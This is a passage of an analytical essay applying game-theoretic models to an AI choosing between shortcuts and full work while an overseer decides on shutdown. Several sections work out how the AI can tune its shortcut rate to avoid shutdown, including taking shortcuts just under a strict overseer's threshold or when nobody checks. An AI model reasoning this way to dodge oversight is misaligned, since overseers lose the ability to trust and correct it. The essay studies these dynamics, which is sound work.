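In the formula, whether the overseer's rule changes with the AI's policy depends on what the modeller puts in for q. Let λ be 1. If the overseer always believes that the AI takes the shortcut 10% of the time, they shut it down 23% of the time, whatever it really does. The AI then gets 2.07 from the shortcut and 1.54 from the full job, so it always takes the shortcut. If the overseer instead knows the AI's true rate, constant shortcuts would raise the shutdown rate to 99.8%. An AI that expects this does best by never taking the shortcut, which lowers the shutdown rate to 12% and gives the AI 1.76.

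Neither version creates a regress of expectations about expectations, because the overseer uses only an estimate of what the AI does and does not reason about what the AI expects.

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, makes both sides noisy. Each responds to the other's actual behaviour, mistakes included. The AI's equation is

q = 1/(1 + exp(λ(2s − 1)))

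and the modeller solves it together with the one for s. With λ = 1, the AI takes the shortcut 38% of the time and the overseer shuts it down 74% of the time. With λ = 5, the figures are 26% and 60%, close to the Nash equilibrium.

Here the overseer's rule does change with the AI's policy. The modeller doesn't have to stop the regress at any particular level, because the two policies only have to be consistent with each other. The model assumes that the overseer makes mistakes in choosing but none in estimating how often the AI takes shortcuts. The modeller also needs a value for λ, usually estimated from past choices.

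### Counting steps of reasoning

Level-k models cut the regress after a set number of steps. A level-0 player follows a habit. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Suppose the overseer's habit is to shut down 10% of jobs:

| Level | Player | Expects | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overseer | – | Shuts down 10% of jobs |
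| 1 | AI | Shutdown 10% of the time | Shortcut |
| 2 | Overseer | Shortcut | Shutdown |
| 3 | AI | Shutdown | Full job |
| 4 | Overseer | Full job | Lets it run |
| 5 | AI | No shutdown | Shortcut |

The literal human and the strategic teacher in the photo-collection example were the bottom steps of a similar ladder.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, report that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. They illustrate level 2 with a sealed-bid auction for a rare book. Daphne assumes that her rival, Apollo, thinks she will bid a random fraction of what the book is worth to her. With the probabilities she attributes to him, his best response is to bid 90% of what it is worth to him. She doesn't know that figure, but thinks it is between $140 and $200 and most likely $170. If the book is worth $175 to her,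 her best bid is about $156. (The overview gives $161.67, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

A level-2 overseer reasons strategically, but about an imagined AI. If the real AI stops taking shortcuts, the overseer's rule stays the same unless their idea of the AI also changes. The predictions also depend heavily on which level the modeller chooses, since a level-1 AI takes the shortcut and a level-3 AI doesn't. A wrong guess about the level matters less in games where higher levels converge on one answer.

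### Overseers with beliefs that change

Interactive partially observable Markov decision processes, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi developed in the 2000s, add learning. The AI assigns probabilities to states of the world and to possible models of the overseer, which can include the overseer's beliefs about the AI. After every step, the AI updates its probabilities and works out how the overseer would have updated theirs. These beliefs about beliefs could continue forever, so the modeller limits them to a chosen depth, where the innermost agent treats the other as part of the environment.

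Suppose the AI thinks the overseer considers two possibilities: the AI is careful and takes the shortcut on 5% of nights, or it is careless and takes it on 50%. The overseer starts out 80% sure that the AI is careful, so they expect a shortcut with probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 14% and let the job run. If they find evidence of a shortcut in the morning, their probability that the AI is careless rises to 71% and the expected rate to 37%, so they shut down the next job. Two clean test runs bring the expected rate down to 23%, and they let the AI run again. An AI that plans ahead can see that a discovered shortcut gains it 1 tonight and loses it 2 on each of the next two nights.

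This overseer's rule for a single night changes with the AI's behaviour, but their rule for turning a whole history into a command never does. They therefore follow a fixed policy with a memory, which the modeller has derived from what the overseer wants and believes. The weak point is the list of AI types, because an overseer who considers only these two will never suspect an AI that takes shortcuts exactly when nobody will check.

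Networks of influence diagrams, from Ya'akov Gal and Avi Pfeffer, allow for uncertainty about how the overseer decides. Each node is an influence diagram that represents one view of the situation, and the links give the probability that an agent decides according to that view. A modeller might assign equal probabilities to an overseer who follows the 10% habit, one who plays the equilibrium and one who reasons to level 2. The chance of a shutdown is then (10% + 50% + 100%)/3, or about 53%, and the AI does slightly better with the full job.

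The diagrams in the mixture determine how far the overseer's rule moves. In this mixture, neither the habit nor the level-2 reasoning responds to the AI's real policy. The regress stops at a diagram that refers to no others. If the links form a loop instead, the modeller has to solve for an equilibrium.

### Deriving the chance node's probabilities

Adversarial risk analysis comes closest to a compromise between Kadane and Larkey's position and Harsanyi's. It supports one decision-maker and treats the other side's choice as a chance node, as Kadane and Larkey wanted. But it gets the node's probabilities by solving the other side's decision problem, which uses the information Harsanyi wanted to keep. In *Insider threat modeling* (2019), for example, an organisation's diagram shows an attacker's decision as a random node. Although the method was designed for opponents, the calculation is the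 same for an overseer who isn't an opponent.

Suppose the AI's developer wants to predict the overseer:

1. The developer writes down the overseer's problem. If a shortcut does harm L and the overseer thinks the AI takes it with probability r, they will shut it down when r is above 2/(2 + L).
2. The developer puts probabilities on what they don't know. Say L is equally likely to be 6 or 18, and r could be anything from 0 to 40%, with all values equally likely.
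3. The developer solves the overseer's problem for every combination. If L is 6, the overseer shuts the AI down when r is above 25%, which has a probability of 37.5%. If L is 18, the threshold is 10% and the probability is 75%.
4. The average, about 56%, goes into the chance node.

In general, the probability of a command is the probability that it would be the overseer's best choice, given the developer's uncertainty about the overseer's utility and beliefs. At 56%, the AI does better with the full job, which is worth 0.875 to it, than with the shortcut, which is worth 0.75. A developer who was sure that L was 6 would have estimated 37.5% and predicted that the AI would take the shortcut.

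The developer could also ask why the overseer believes what they do about the AI, which means modelling the overseer's model of the AI. Banks and colleagues suggest adding such levels only as long as the analyst has information to use, and then assigning a deliberately vague distribution. Here, that distribution is the even spread from 0 to 40%. The choice of range matters a good deal, because with a spread from 0 to 30% the chance of a shutdown drops to 42% and the AI does better with the shortcut.

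The 56% chance of a shutdown doesn't depend on the AI's real policy, because the overseer in this version can't see it. If the developer publishes the AI's shortcut rate, the probability has to depend on that rate. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) makes the same point about any decision that an intelligent opponent can observe. With a published rate, the chance of a shutdown is zero below 10%, 50% between 10% and 25%, and 100% above 25%. The AI does best with a rate just under 10%, the most that the stricter kind of overseer would accept.

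Banks and colleagues show that when one side moves first and the other sees the move, as here, their method gives the same answer as a standard game in which one player is unsure of the other's type. The answers can differ when neither side sees the other's move. They admit that the method takes a lot of work. Still, it seems the soundest of these models for someone advising one side, because its guesses are explicit and the adviser can change them one at a time.

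### Who is using the model?

To plan, an AI needs only a correct forecast of what the overseer would do under each policy the AI might adopt, whichever model produces the forecast.

An outside analyst who wants to predict both sides needs more than adversarial risk analysis. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) notes that the method solves the problem for only one player and doesn't look for an equilibrium. In the overnight job, the developer's analysis predicts that the overseer will shut the AI down 56% of the time and that the AI will always do the full job. An overseer who knew this about the AI would never shut it down, so both predictions can be right on the first night but are unlikely to stay right for long.

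The overseer may also read the model. They will find their own command in the diagram, perhaps with "50%" next to "shut down".

### Can you put a probability on your own choice?

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are deciding between. Spohn's simplest argument is that such probabilities are useless because a person picks the option they like most, however probable it is.

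Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, gives a longer argument based on betting. Suppose the overseer thinks shutting the job down is better than letting it run, and someone offers them a ticket that pays 10 if they shut it down.

1. The overseer can buy the ticket and then shut the AI down, so the ticket is worth buying at any price below 10.
2. If the price a person will pay measures their probability, the overseer must be certain that they will shut it down.
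3. If they are certain that they won't let it run, then letting it run isn't a real option for them.
4. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only real options are ever the best ones, and a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out.

Levi finds this conclusion unacceptable and rejects the assumption that led to it, which is that the overseer assigns probabilities to their own options and uses them to weigh bets.

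Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that the ticket changes the probability it is supposed to measure, because it gives the overseer a new reason to shut the AI down. This shows only that bets are a bad way to measure a person's probabilities for their own choices. Levi accepts that a person could have such probabilities without contradiction, but thinks they would be useless for deliberation. Rabinowicz suggests that a person could use them to spend less time thinking about options they are unlikely to choose.

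Hájek disputes other steps in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Rational people needn't be certain that they will choose rationally, and they may not have worked out yet which option is best. Someone who decides to toss a fair coin between two equally good options should give each a probability of one-half.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a narrower version of the claim. They compare a person making a decision to an airport arrivals board while its flaps are turning. The old arrival time may be on record somewhere, but nobody should rely on it until the board has finished updating. Similarly, an overseer who is still deciding whether to shut an AI down can answer "Will you shut it down?" only by making the decision. Other people can still forecast what the overseer will do. This version survives Hájek's objections fairly well, partly because it lets people remember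 what they earlier expected to do.

Levi points out that the argument also affects Aumann's theorem, because a common prior gives each player probabilities for their own choices. Rabinowicz agrees that this may be a serious difficulty. Aumann had already answered that the model takes the point of view of an outside observer. The probabilities express the other players' uncertainty about each player, who does not choose by tossing coins.

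So the 50% in the diagram describes the AI's or the analyst's uncertainty, and gives the overseer no reason to choose either command. To decide, the overseer needs to know what is likely to happen if they shut the AI down and if they don't. Both sides of the philosophical dispute accept probabilities of that kind. The overseer can therefore treat their own command as a decision node and use the rest of the diagram, except for any total that already includes the 50%, such as the estimate of how much good the AI will do tonight.

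An overseer who has seen the forecast can also defy it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the related claim that outside observers can't always predict what a free agent will do, even if they have full information about the agent and the agent doesn't choose at random.

Levi's argument covers only the choice a person is making now, and he allows people to predict their own future choices. Suppose the overseer knows from past shifts that at 3 a.m. they ignore 30% of alarms, whether or not the alarm is genuine, and that half of alarms mean the AI has taken the shortcut. They then lose an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2) = 0.6 per alarm. At 5 p.m. they can reasonably model their 3 a.m. command as a chance node, and set the machine to stop automatically whenever the alarm sounds.
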